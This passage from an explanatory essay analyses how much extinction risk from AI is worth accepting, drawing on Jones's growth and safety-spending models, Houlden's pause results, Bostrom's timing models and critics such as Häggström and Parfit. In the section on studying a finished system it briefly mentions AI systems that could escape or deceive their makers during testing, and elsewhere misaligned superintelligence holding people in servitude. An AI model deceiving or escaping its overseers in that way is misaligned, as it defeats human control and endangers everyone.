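With 10% growth, the gap shrinks by 12% a year instead of 4% and is worth only 1/0.12, or 8.3. Fast growth therefore provides two-thirds of the gain from infinite consumption, which is why the two cutoffs are so close. But if the curvature is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers curvatures above 1.

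### Why longer life moves the cutoff so much

Halving mortality raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29% at a curvature of 2, far more than moving from fast growth to infinite consumption does. Extra goods can only raise a person's utility from 6 towards 7 in each year they would have lived anyway, while an extra year of life adds the full 6 or 7. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change each person's chance of being alive.

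In the calculation, lower mortality reduces the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of the ceiling from 350 to 467. Subtracting the remaining gap of about 9 gives 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Growth contributes little to this cutoff, which would still be about 26% if AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%. With halved mortality and infinite consumption, the cutoff would be at least 25% however sharply the utility function curved, because the gain in years of life does not depend on how much people value goods.

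A reduction in mortality much smaller than a doubling of life expectancy can also raise the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk. If AI brought 10% growth and cut the yearly death rate by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, the cutoff would double to 9.7%. In the model, it makes no difference whether AI saves those lives from cancer or from a nuclear war that would have killed everyone. This supports Aaronson's reasoning that a risk from AI can be worth taking if AI removes enough of the background risk.

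This result depends on two questionable assumptions. Jones assumes that a successful AI would cut mortality immediately, which requires new treatments to reach people as soon as the AI exists. He also gives everyone the same chance of death at every age, so in his model an 80-year-old expects to live another hundred years even without AI. In reality, old people have much less to lose and might accept a higher risk for the same treatment. Nick Bostrom has built a separate model based on the life expectancy of people alive now.

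### Patience can lower the cutoff or raise it

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious only if AI does not lengthen lives. In that case, lowering the discount rate, before mortality, from 1% to −0.45% a year reduces the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% at a curvature of 2. (The rate can be negative because it allows for births, so later years contain more people.) To a patient planner, AI only brings people close to the ceiling sooner than ordinary growth eventually would, while extinction would destroy a long and prosperous future. As the total discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

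If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%. After this change, the discount rate including mortality is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The ceiling is worth eleven times as much at the lower rate, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to about ten in eleven.

Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so halving mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and much of the 91% comes from this growth. He therefore also considers a world without endless population growth, where the same number of people are born every year and live either 100 or 200 years. With no discounting, doubling lifespan still doubles total wellbeing, so the cutoff is 50%. That is a safer guide than 91% to the combined effect of patience and longer life, though it still rests on counting a world with twice as many people alive as twice as good.

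In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tested how the value placed on additional people changes the results. Jones's original settings gave a cutoff of about 30% for acceptable extinction risk. When AI raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff was 52%. It fell to 36% if value rose only with the logarithm of the population, and to 8% under a more sharply curved function in which additional people added almost nothing.

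The 36% is unreliable because harsimony simplified the formula by setting today's population equal to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the present population starts out with the same value as an extinct one. The 8% is more informative. It suggests that the high cutoffs disappear if longer lives matter only because they increase the number of people alive, and if a larger population is hardly better than a smaller one. But this version leaves out most people's desire to live longer for their own sake.

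### Evidence on the curvature

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about tiny risks, such as whether to take a slightly more dangerous job. Jones uses this estimate to fix v at today's consumption, then uses the utility function to evaluate large risks rather than simply multiplying the estimate up. The evidence therefore supports his model for small changes, but the extinction cutoffs depend on parts of the utility curve that nobody has observed.

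A person with any of Jones's three utility functions would accept a one-off 1% chance of death in exchange for a permanent increase in consumption of between 6% and 7%, so a survey or a study of wages could hardly tell the three apart. For a 10% chance, someone with log utility would want nearly twice as much consumption, and someone with a curvature of 2 would want three times as much. At a curvature of 3, no increase in consumption would be enough. A government could therefore measure the value of a statistical life perfectly and still not know which utility function best describes its citizens.

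The curvature can also be estimated from how the value of a statistical life changes with income. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides on Jones's later work by Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites studies in which 1% more income goes with a 0.5% to 1% higher value of a statistical life. In Jones's framework, this percentage equals the curvature plus 1/v. Taking 1/v as 1/6 gives a curvature of only about 0.3 to 0.8, which would mean that wellbeing has no ceiling.

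If Lashkari's range applied at every level of wealth, the planner would accept almost any risk for a large enough increase in consumption. But the studies compare people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, so they do not show what a hundredfold increase would be worth to someone who already lives comfortably. Utility could level off at incomes beyond those in the data. Harsimony says that measured curvature is around 1.5. At that value, Jones's model gives cutoffs of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption, with mortality unchanged. The 10% cutoff equals the median researcher's p(doom), so a modest disagreement about curvature could reverse the decision.

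Lashkari also asks what a planner should do when nobody knows the probability of extinction. The model uses a single probability, but a planner averse to ambiguity might choose the option that does best under the worst plausible estimate. If the plausible range is 1% to 25%, the middle half of the researchers' answers, the planner would act as if the risk were 25%. At a curvature of 2, that would rule out pursuing AI for growth alone but still allow it if mortality also halved.

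### Everyone at once

In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, just as it would be in a count of expected deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the first case worse and says that counting it as worse could lower the cutoffs for acceptable risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give a formal reason to treat extinction risk separately from individual mortality. They compare a selfish person, who cares only about their own consumption, with the head of a family who cares equally about later generations. For the selfish person, the yearly extinction hazard M and the individual death rate m add up. The family can replace people who die by having children, so if its size stays constant, individual deaths do not reduce the expected value of its future. Extinction still does, because nobody would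 be left to have children.

This weakens Jones's results on longer life. If the head of the family cared only about the family's total wellbeing, and its size stayed constant because fewer births matched fewer deaths, a medical cure would raise the total only by improving its members' lives. The benefit that lifts the cutoff from 4.9% to 29% would mostly vanish. Few people would accept that view of a cure for cancer, since it implies that a birth fully makes up for a parent's death. Still, the 29% depends on valuing longer lives in themselves or on counting a larger population as better.

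### Pausing before deployment

Jones's planner can adopt AI or refuse it, but cannot wait for safer AI. Jones recognises this limitation and says that delay may be optimal as long as it still reduces the risk. Houlden extended the first model to find out how much delay would help.

Houlden first let consumption grow at 2% a year even without AI. In the case closest to log utility, with 10% growth under AI and a 1% hazard, this shortened the optimal period of AI use from 37 to 15 years. (Jones's 40 years becomes 37 because Houlden uses a curvature of 1.01.) In another case the planner no longer used AI at all. At a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 2%, starting to use AI would be justified only if the hazard were below about 0.6% a year. The effect was much smaller when AI brought 30% growth, because ordinary growth is then a poor substitute for AI growth.

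Houlden next tested a six-month pause. He assumed 30% growth under AI and a 1% yearly hazard, which the pause would reduce to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause increased expected welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9%. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while typical losses were around 0.4%. He did not include spending on safety research during the pause, and he noted that waiting alone is unlikely to make AI safer.

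For pauses of any length, he assumed that the hazard would fall by 10% or 20% a year. At the slower rate, a five-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause reduces it to 0.27%. His original results suggested that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either the curvature or the discount rate was low. On August 14, 2025, he added a correction explaining that his code had searched near its starting point and missed better answers further away. With new code, pausing was optimal in more cases. He left the old table in place, so people who cite it will understate the case for a pause.

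Jones's second model can also favor delay if safety work is effective. With a curvature of 2, 10% growth and halved mortality, the cutoff is 29%. If the risk is 10% today and waiting ten years would cut it to below about 5%, waiting is better than going ahead, even after counting the growth and years of life lost in the meantime.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even if AI is coming anyway, its risk may be worth reducing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, provided the spending is effective.

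His model adds diminishing returns to safety spending. The main case has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and safety spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The planner spends until the last dollar saves a dollar's worth of expected lives. With a curvature of 2 and no value placed on future generations, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

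| Change from the main case | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values for the risk, the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1%. The best amount was zero in 33% of the runs, which happens when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, an initial risk of 0.1% would not justify any spending.

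These results also show that a risk low enough to accept may still be worth spending heavily to reduce. At a curvature of 2, the planner would go ahead with AI at a 1% risk, which is well below the 4.9% cutoff, but would also spend nearly a sixth of national income to bring the risk down to 0.67%.

Jones compares his figures with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He grants that 4% was not necessarily the right amount. Lashkari objects that Covid deaths were visible and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the risk from AI is more speculative and it is unclear what society would be buying. He suggests also comparing AI risk with climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

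Lashkari's objection about what the money buys is the strongest one. Nobody has measured how much an extra $100 billion of safety research would reduce the probability of extinction, and Jones assumed how effective the spending would be. The 15.8% of GDP in his main case would be about $4.7 trillion a year for the United States, but in his October 2025 talk he argued for much less, saying that it was easy to justify $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP. Justifying the smaller sum requires much weaker assumptions. He suggested that a tax on the chips used for AI could pay for safety work, since the risks AI companies create fall partly on other people.

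### Whether fear of extinction makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner see a psychological obstacle to such spending. People who believe that humanity may not survive have less reason to sacrifice for the future. In their model, a yearly extinction hazard raises the discount rate by about the same amount, however much people care about their descendants. If people recognise a hazard of 1% a year and have no other reason to discount, a benefit 50 years from now counts for about 60% of its full value, or about 36% if the hazard is 2%. Acknowledging the danger would therefore make long-term investments less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction.

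Paradoxically, the same reduction in a permanent hazard adds less time when the hazard is higher. At a hazard of 1% a year, humanity can expect to survive 100 years, and lowering it to 0.9% adds about 11. At 10% a year, humanity can expect only ten years, and lowering the hazard to 9.9% adds about five weeks. In Jones's spending model, by contrast, the risk comes once and a long future follows if people survive it. A higher risk then justifies spending more to reduce it, and the optimal share of GDP rises from 8.3% to 23.2% as the initial risk goes from 0.5% to 2%.

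Growiec and Prettner have not tested whether people who become more worried about extinction become less patient. They also allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause or a line of safety research, will lower the hazard. Those people can expect a longer future and so have more reason to pay for the measure. Since all such measures are meant to lower the hazard, the paradox applies mainly to measures whose success is doubtful or decades away.

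## The case for accepting high risk for the sake of people alive now

At the higher curvatures in Jones's model, longer lives justified far more risk of extinction than extra wealth did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his whole argument on longer life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when superintelligence should arrive if the aim is to give people alive now the longest and best lives, and concludes that even a high probability of extinction is often worth accepting.

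Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges a decision by its effects on people who exist now. In several earlier papers he took an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people, but he sets that aside here.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, a game that almost no prize could make sensible, because someone who refuses to play goes on living. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live for several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. She could reasonably accept a risk that would be absurd for a healthy person.

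In this comparison, the disease stands for ageing and everything else that kills people. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive now will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. In reply to the title of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases, reverse ageing, and help prevent wars and engineered pandemics, so on his view refusing to build it would mean choosing to let everyone die of other causes.

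The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a failed operation kills a patient who agreed to it and was already close to death, while a failed launch would also kill healthy children who could have waited decades for a safer one. Bostrom's claim is that people's life expectancy is higher on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. He calls this "clear" in the working paper but only "plausible" in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version posted on a discussion forum.

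### The break-even risk

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. For life after a successful launch, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

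(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that p must be below **97%**. This is the break-even rule with years of life as the measure of value.

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if all 60 years were twice as good.

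In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates that a launch raises life expectancy only if the risk of extinction is below 97%. Replying to a reader's comment on the paper, he wrote that calling that level acceptable would risk being "highly misleading". Readers could easily take it that way, because the paper's tables have the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". The figure also leaves out the option of waiting, and including it changes the answer more than anything else in the paper.

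### Waiting for a safer launch

In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives the longest life expectancy. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 the rate after it (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk falls. Rearranging his formula for the best date gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

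**p\* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)**

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%, far below 97%. The threshold is this low because, at a risk of 20%, waiting a year already loses about as much as it gains. The risk falls to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which deprives them of a long life only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is also two points. The best delay from that starting point is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting gains five points and loses little more than one, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

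Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. At an initial risk of 50%, the best course is to launch at once if the risk falls by 1% a year, because people would die of old age while the risk barely moved. If it falls by 99% a year, a year's wait removes nearly all of it, and there is little reason to wait longer. The longest delays come when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but worth having. With a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the best delay is about 31 years. (The paper's table gives 14.3, an error that a commenter on the forum noticed.)

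The same commenter worried that a society that repeated the calculation every year would keep deciding to wait and never launch. That does not follow, because the risk falls while the society waits, which shortens the remaining wait.

A more serious problem is that the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Like Jones, Bostrom gives people of every age the same yearly chance of dying, and he sets it at 2.5% to produce the right average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day are about 62 million a year, only 0.75% of the world's population, since most people alive today will not die for decades. With 0.75% in the formula, and the risk again falling by 10% a year, the threshold drops from 19% to 6%. The threshold would rise gradually as today's population aged, but for an initial risk of 20% the best delay would be closer to ten years than to eight months.

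### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year. This lengthens the wait before launch, because it reduces the value of the longer life AI could bring much more than the value of the life people already expect. At that rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years of life today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. The break-even risk, compared with never launching, drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life 1,200 years from now as much as a year in the next decade.

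If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the wait becomes shorter and the break-even risk rises to 72%. This effect has a limit, because once the future is far better than the present, all that matters is the chance of reaching it, and a reckless launch lowers that chance. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, no improvement in the quality of life could justify launching immediately at a risk above 34%. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

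He then allows for the possibility that each extra year is worth less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. Valuing later years less makes people more cautious, which lengthens the wait again. He sets the curvature, which measures how quickly the value of extra years falls, at 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Someone with that curvature would refuse the coin flip but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years (after discounting), which many people would surely refuse too. Using a higher curvature, as he does in his appendix, adds less than a year to the delays below.

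The delays are for a risk that falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Delay at 5% initial risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at launch after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
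| Diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 18–21% |

These assumptions matter less than the speed of safety progress. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following results for an initial risk of 50% with all four assumptions in place:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 50% |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 48% |
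| 10% | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 1.3% |
| 99% | 11 months | 0.6% |

Two people with the same values and the same p(doom) could therefore have thresholds of 48% and 1.3% only because they disagree about how quickly safety research would reduce the risk. Nobody has measured that rate, and Bostrom does not claim to know it.

### Studying the finished system

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress will speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it and use its abilities in their work. Progress would later slow, because they would solve the easiest problems first. In one scenario the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that.

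If such a system already existed, the best pause before launching it would be about four months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when safety progress slows. The first 1.3 years roughly halve the risk, so someone who started at 50% would launch at about 26%.

Risk falls fastest once the system exists, so building it sooner can be better for people alive now. Suppose it would normally take five years to build, and the risk would fall by 5% a year during that time. If the initial risk is 50% and people could skip those five years, the best plan in the model is to skip them, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Humanity would face a 26% risk, rather than the 20% it would face on the slower schedule.

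That trade looks worse when one counts deaths. Six percentage points of extinction risk amount to about 490 million expected deaths, while ordinary causes kill about 310 million people in five years. Moving faster comes out ahead in the model partly because the model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which roughly triples the deaths from ordinary causes, and partly because survivors begin their better lives five years earlier.

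The model also places all the danger at launch. People who fear loss of control mostly fear systems that could escape or deceive their makers during testing. With such a system, the pause would itself be dangerous, and hurrying to reach it would be harder to justify.

Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In this version nobody knows whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom's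 tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they would be little help to someone with a threshold of 1%.

### Priority for the worst off

Bostrom's last refinement gives extra weight to people who are badly off, which favours an earlier launch. People who are poor or ill have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and those near death cannot wait for better odds. (The young have more reason to wait, so their interests conflict with those of the old.) He gives no number for this effect.

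A different view of who is badly off would lengthen the wait. Someone might think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. Most of the 1,400 years would then be worth little, and a launch would mainly threaten young people who have not yet had their 70 years. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but people unwilling to give up more than a month might also be reluctant to gamble all the time they have left.

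### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom summarizes his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build the most capable systems, then slow down, study them and be ready to pause before using them widely. He expects the best pause to last months or a few years.

He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one. It could also drive the work into secret programmes or less careful countries. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and then nobody would get the benefits.

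He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because that needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimated that lead at only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years, the best length in several of his scenarios, would outlast it, so pausing for the best length would often require an agreement between rivals.

### Doubts about 1,400-year lives

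Bostrom admitted to a reader that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Some readers thought the figure was far too low, since people might one day copy their minds into computers. Others doubted that superintelligence would bring long lives to most people.

If all years count equally, the break-even risk stays high even when much longer lives are unlikely. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a safe superintelligence leads to 1,400-year lives, and otherwise people live as long as they do now. Average life expectancy after a safe launch is 176 years, and the break-even risk is still 77%. But with a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk falls to about 7%, close to the figures Jones gets from growth alone. Anyone who doubts the medical benefits and also cares less about the distant future therefore has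 no reason to accept the very high break-even risks.

One commenter imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would get the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 80,000. This case is extreme, since treatments usually become cheaper, but the model does assume that everyone benefits as soon as the launch succeeds.

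Another commenter pointed out that AI could leave people worse off than dead, for example in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. Technology that can prolong good lives could also prolong bad ones. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of building one could be even higher than the tolerable probability of extinction.

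### Medicine from less capable AI

If narrower AI could slow ageing, people would have much less reason to gamble on superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a very safe launch, since most people alive now could expect to see it.

Even a much smaller medical advance would lower the threshold for launching. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the threshold would drop from 19% to 10%, assuming the risk falls by 10% a year. The break-even risk against never launching would fall only from 97% to 94%, which is another reason not to rely on that figure.

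Bostrom also tests a case in which life extension succeeds completely, and people reach life expectancies of 1,400 years before anyone launches superintelligence. With his 3% discount rate and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. With a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause is 14.9 years. People would still launch eventually, because he assumes that superintelligence makes life better as well as longer.

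Bostrom doubts that narrower AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. The same delays would slow treatments invented by a superintelligence, though his model, like Jones's, leaves them out. A critic on the forum complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow, and that help from AI short of superintelligence is another reason to place any pause as late as possible. He gave no probability, which is a large gap in his argument because the main benefit he expects from superintelligence is medical.

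### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that one can read the probability of doom as the expected fraction of the population that dies. A reader pointed out that, on this reading, if a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth taking, so is a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, yet almost everyone would call the second monstrous.

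Bostrom first replied that the simple model does not make 97% acceptable. The reader answered that the objection applies equally to the better models, with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. A plan to kill that share of people outright would kill about 2.7 billion so that the rest could live longer. That plan would leave survivors who could have children, while the gamble might leave nobody, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should find the gamble worse.

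His second reply was that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even when the expected results are the same. The lottery would also leave people with radically unequal lives. Most people distinguish between killing someone and exposing them to a risk. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills three patients in ten, but may not kill three patients to cure seven others. But the surgeon needs each patient's consent, and the more the argument relies on the comparison with surgery, the more it requires similar consent from everyone exposed to the risk from AI. The objection shows that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to make a risk acceptable, though it does not refute the calculation.

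### What people want besides long lives

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper for measuring only how long and how well people live. He thinks an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would think the questioner was on drugs rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which Häggström would want from a solid majority of the world's population.

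Häggström's guess is not based on a survey, and people who find a 1,000-year life ridiculous might answer differently if a doctor offered them one. He correctly notes that in some of the paper's cases, launching at once is best even at a 95% risk, but those cases all assume that safety never improves and that people do not discount the future. With a 3% discount rate, the same risk and no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch.

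His stronger objection is that the restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom argue for haste and then say that he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom wrote on the forum that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his considered position. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethical view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. That is a normal way to do philosophy, but Bostrom also states in the paper, without any such condition, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, and readers will remember that sentence better than the restriction.

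Many existing people also want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they want to hurry for hers. This works for relatives already alive, but great-grandchildren who do not exist yet have no wish to hurry that could offset anyone's concern for them. When readers raised the wish that the world should not end, he said it belonged in the separate analysis from the impersonal view.

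A reader tested how much that wish would matter by supposing, in Bostrom's first timing model, that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 more years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. In this model, a long wait reduces existing people's life expectancy surprisingly little, so even a weak concern for the future can outweigh the loss.

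### Putting existing people first

Some people think the interests of existing people should dominate the decision. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* goes further than Bostrom and would usually favour the billions alive today over speculation about what might happen in millions of years. The commenter argues that if more than 10²³ possible future people each get significant weight, everyone now alive will count for almost nothing in comparison, and that no moral theory with that result deserves to be taken seriously.

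The commenter also denies that most people feel strongly about the distant future. Birth rates are falling, political debate is almost entirely about the living, and people in one survey did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. An opponent replied that governments plan for centuries of nuclear waste, and that nearly any politician would be horrified if the whole world became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to treating all possible people equally. The evidence fits that middle position best, since people can care much more about the living and still think extinction would be a terrible loss.

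The same defender says that a government that delays a cure harms the patients who die waiting, just as a gunman who stopped a surgeon from operating would harm the patient. Critics answered that failing to speed up a cure is not the same as causing a disease. They contrasted a factory that emits a carcinogen with a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure, whom no patient could sue. The defender has a point, because a government that forcibly stops research does more than a scientist who retires. But a company whose AI might kill everyone resembles the factory at least as closely as it resembles the surgeon.

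Someone who cares mainly about existing people can still oppose rushing, because extinction would kill all of them. Another commenter, who takes person-affecting views seriously and gives special weight to preventing suffering, thinks a civilisation as badly coordinated as ours should perhaps not launch superintelligence at all. The defender who wants to speed up admits that the case for doing so depends largely on believing the risk is low, and does not rely on Bostrom's models, under which much higher risks would be acceptable.

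## The case that future generations lower the limit

Nick Bostrom reached a far more cautious conclusion about new technology in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) than he did 23 years later, when he compared superintelligence to risky surgery. The 2003 paper mainly takes the impersonal view, on which extinction is much worse than 8.3 billion deaths because it also prevents all later lives.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared two wars, as David Thorstad recounts in *High risk, low reward*. One kills 99% of humanity and the other kills everyone. With today's population, the second would kill only 83 million more people. Parfit thought it many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for billions of years. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the same reason for fearing extinction. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a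 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe* (2020) describes the loss as "the greater part of the book of human history left unwritten".

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom began with an apparent reason for anyone who wants as many good lives as possible to develop technology as fast as they can. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

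Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can speed up or slow down technology by years or decades at most. A ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, far less than the hundredth lost on average to one percentage point of extinction risk. He concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He advised anyone who wants the greatest total wellbeing to "minimize existential risk", which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

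Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of the future's expected length, so the acceptable delay depends on how long the future is and whether its later years count in full. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year, as Jones's planner does before adjusting for population and mortality, values an endless stream of equally good years as much as 100 undiscounted years. For them, the same reduction in risk is worth a delay of only about one year.

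Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. He thought people who care mainly about the living would have to weigh safety against speed, since everyone now alive would die before the benefits arrived if the delay were long. He works out that trade-off in detail in his 2026 paper, so the two papers differ mostly in whose lives he counts.

### When to stop waiting

Waiting ten million years may be unwise even for someone willing to do it, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. In 2021 Binder published a simple model of this problem, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites among its predecessors. In the model, humanity faces a risk of extinction from other causes every year until it launches superintelligence. The launch then either secures humanity's full potential or kills everyone. The only aim is to maximise the probability of success, so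 the model ignores anything good or bad that happens during the wait.

Let p be the probability that a launch today would fail, r the relative rate at which safety research reduces p each year, and m the yearly hazard of losing the prize while waiting. Another year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by r × p. But there is a probability m of losing the prize during that year, and this matters only in the fraction 1 − p of cases where the launch would have succeeded. The gain and the loss are equal when

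r × p = m × (1 − p),

which gives the launch rule:

**p\* = m / (m + r)**

It is better to wait when the risk is above p\* and to launch when it is below. Bostrom's first timing model for existing people has nearly the same rule, with a small correction for the risk of death they would still face after the launch.

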